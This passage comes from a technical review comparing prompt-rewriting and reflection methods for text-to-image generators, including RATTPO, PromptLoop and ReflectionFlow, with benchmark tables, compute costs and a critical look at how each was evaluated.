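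The gains over the original prompt are probably somewhat inflated. The search picks the version with the highest average over three images, and the reported result appears to be that same average, so some winning versions will have scored well partly by luck. The paraphrases also benefit from this, but the original prompt does not. The same reward is used both to guide the search and to measure its success, so these scores can't be used to detect reward hacking.

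RATTPO makes 160 × 3 = 480 images for one request. Kim and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10 minutes with Stable Diffusion, an older and faster generator. Wu and colleagues measured about 20 seconds per image for FLUX.1-dev on one A100 GPU, so the same search would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. Training RePrompt took about six hours on eight such GPUs, which is the GPU time of about 18 of these searches, but each later request needs only one image. Search makes sense when the reward is new or a single image is worth the wait.

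### PromptLoop: changing the prompt while the image forms

A generator usually follows the same prompt from noise to finished image. PromptLoop (Lee and Ye) changes the prompt during generation. Its rewriter is a small VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained with reinforcement learning while the generator stays frozen.

During training, the rewriter receives the user's request, the latest prompt and a preview of the unfinished image. The preview comes from the generator's own prediction. For a flow model, with the noisy mixture xₜ and the predicted velocity v, the estimate of the finished picture is

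x̂₀ = xₜ − t·v

Lee and Ye use the equivalent formula for older diffusion models. The estimate is blurry early on and sharpens as t falls. The rewriter writes a new prompt, the generator continues with it, and a reward model scores only the finished image. The prompt changes twice per image during training and five times in normal use, without additional sampling steps.

The researchers added the components one at a time, using Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ImageReward as the reward.

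| Version | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.082 | 0.2678 |
| Untrained rewriter | −0.232 | 0.2617 |
| Trained rewriter, one prompt per image | 0.434 | 0.2684 |
| Trained rewriter, five changes | 0.491 | 0.2690 |
| The same, with previews during training | 0.632 | 0.2701 |

Training a rewriter to write one prompt per image produced 64% of the total gain in ImageReward, and the previews added another 26%. HPSv2, a preference measure not used as the reward, rose much less. The scores for one prompt per image are identical to those Lee and Ye list for RePrompt, so they probably compared PromptLoop with a reduced version of itself rather than with the rewriter that Wu and colleagues trained.

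PromptLoop doesn't need the preview after training. Lee and Ye put a placeholder where the image would go, and the rewriter can write all five prompts in advance. It then can't respond to a mistake in the current image, such as a missing window, but it has learned a sequence of prompts that usually works for a given kind of request. Previews can therefore improve a rewriter that sees them only during training, just as written critiques improved the judge JRM, which scores without writing any.

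Lee and Ye argue that changing prompts is less prone to reward hacking than changing the generator's weights. Tuning SDXL's weights with ReFL raised ImageReward from 0.724 to 1.012 but lowered HPSv2 from 0.2805 to 0.2740. PromptLoop, which changes prompts instead, raised ImageReward to 1.095 without lowering HPSv2. This fits their argument, but the comparison covers only one tuning method, and most of their evidence for reward hacking comes from inspecting sample images.

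Prompt rewriting can also be combined with tuning the generator's weights. DDPO, which tunes the weights with reinforcement learning, raised Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.605 on ImageReward, and adding PromptLoop raised it further to 0.984. If this holds for newer generators, prompt rewriting is more a complement to reinforcement learning than a substitute for it. But PromptLoop barely helped the fast generator SDXL-Turbo, raising its GenEval score from 0.545 to 0.548.

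### ReflectionFlow: a written correction or another try

ReflectionFlow, the system in *From Reflection to Perfection*, comes closest to testing whether written feedback works better than just trying again. After each image, a VLM writes a reflection, a short instruction for fixing what is wrong. A corrector then makes a new image from the prompt, the reflection and the flawed image. In the RationalRewards loop for text-to-image generation, the generator instead makes a new image from the revised prompt alone.

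An ordinary generator can't use a reflection in this way, so the researchers fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev on a million examples. Each example has a flawed image, a better image and a reflection. The examples come from four sources:

- images that an object detector and fixed rules had checked against the prompt
- images that several reward models had ranked
- pairs made from a short and a detailed version of the same prompt
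- existing image-editing data

The flawed image enters the network as tokens alongside the text and the noisy new image, much as the source image does in Step1X-Edit. For part of the training, the researchers left out both the flawed image and the reflection so that the model could still generate images from a prompt alone.

Some reflections correct a clear mistake. For the prompt "a photo of four colored pencils", one reflection is "Remove two pencils from the group to leave only four pencils visible". Others only describe how the better image differs. *From Reflection to Perfection* includes a prompt about a woman skating on a frozen lake, where the reflection specifies a white sweater and skirt that the prompt doesn't mention. Such examples teach the corrector to follow instructions but don't teach the VLM to identify faults.

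The main experiment gave each method 32 images per prompt and had a separate VLM select the best one. These are the GenEval scores.

| Method | Images | Counting | Position | Attributes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 1 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| New noise | 32 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| New noise and prompts | 32 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| New noise, prompts and reflections | 32 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

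Generating more images and choosing the best produced three quarters of the total gain. Rewriting the prompt added 0.02 and reflection another 0.04. The full system's advantage over new noise alone comes entirely from object positions, because the changes in the other five categories cancel out. RePrompt also helped FLUX.1-dev most on position. A generator that nearly always misplaces two objects gains little from new noise, but a clear description or correction can help.

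The last step adds the fine-tuned corrector and the reflections together, so the improvement could come from the written feedback, from access to the flawed image, or from training on a million better images. The researchers report that ReflectionFlow also beat ordinary fine-tuning baselines, which makes the training data alone a less likely explanation. Running the same corrector with reflections shuffled between images would test whether the content of the reflections matters.

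The gains were largest on hard prompts, where the share of correct images rose from 0.10 to 0.81. Simply making more attempts could explain much of this gain. If each image independently had a 10% chance of being correct, 32 attempts would include at least one correct image 97% of the time, and a perfect judge would find it. Repeated attempts would help less in practice, because some prompts fail almost every time.

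The judge that selects the final image also limits the result. The main experiment used a judge designed for GenEval, but selecting with GenEval's own answers would have raised ReflectionFlow's score from 0.91 to 0.98.

Reflection also involves dividing a fixed number of images between deeper correction and fresh starts. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (2026) divides them into M parallel attempts of T rounds each. With 16 images, for example, a program could correct one image over 16 rounds or four images over four rounds each. After each round, a critic decides whether to continue, stop, start again or return to an earlier image. The RationalRewards loop cannot return to an earlier image.

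### Training a critic on the results of its advice

RationalRewards learned its critiques by imitation, and nothing in its published training rewards it for advice that leads to a better image. RePrompt and PromptLoop do learn from the resulting image, but they write prompts rather than critiques. Training a critic in the same way would require a reward for each piece of advice, such as

reward = score after following the advice − score after trying again without it

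The second term removes the gain from trying again. If an image scores 4 and the next one scores 7 with the critique but 6.5 with the original prompt, the critique is credited with 0.5 points rather than 3.

Two systems from 2026 use parts of this idea. One of them, *PRISM*, trains a model that gives feedback on the generated image and refines the prompt. With one round of refinement, it scored 88.9 on TIFA, which uses questions about the image to check whether it matches the prompt. Refinement without training scored 86.3 with the same inference compute. The gain could come from better feedback or from better use of that feedback in the new prompt.

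In *UniEvo-VL* (2026), one VLM criticizes the first image's content, any text in it and its visual quality. Another VLM, without access to the image, turns the criticism into a revised prompt. The system then generates a second image and checks it against the original request. If it passes, the revised prompt becomes extra information for the teacher in self-distillation, where a model learns from its own outputs under better conditions. This check can reject advice that sounds plausible but doesn't work. However, it doesn't directly reward the critic for better advice, and without a second attempt from the original prompt, it can credit the advice for an image that passed by chance.

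The table compares the methods, with the RationalRewards loop for reference. The last column shows how many images each method makes for one request after training.

| Method | When it acts | Input to the rewriter or critic | What its developers trained | Generator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RePrompt | Before the image | The request | Language model | 1 |
| PromptEnhancer | Before the image | The request | Language model | 1 |
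| Rewriter from Chen and colleagues | Before the image | The request | Language model | 1 |
| RATTPO | Between rounds of finished images | The request, earlier prompts, their scores and a hint | Nothing | 480 |
| PromptLoop | During denoising | The request, the latest prompt and, in training, a preview of the image | VLM that rewrites prompts | 1, with five prompt changes |
| ReflectionFlow | After each image | The request, the finished image and its scores | Generator and the VLM that writes reflections | 32 in the main test |
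| RationalRewards loop | After the first image | The request, the finished image and, for edits, the source image | Reward model | 1 or 2 |
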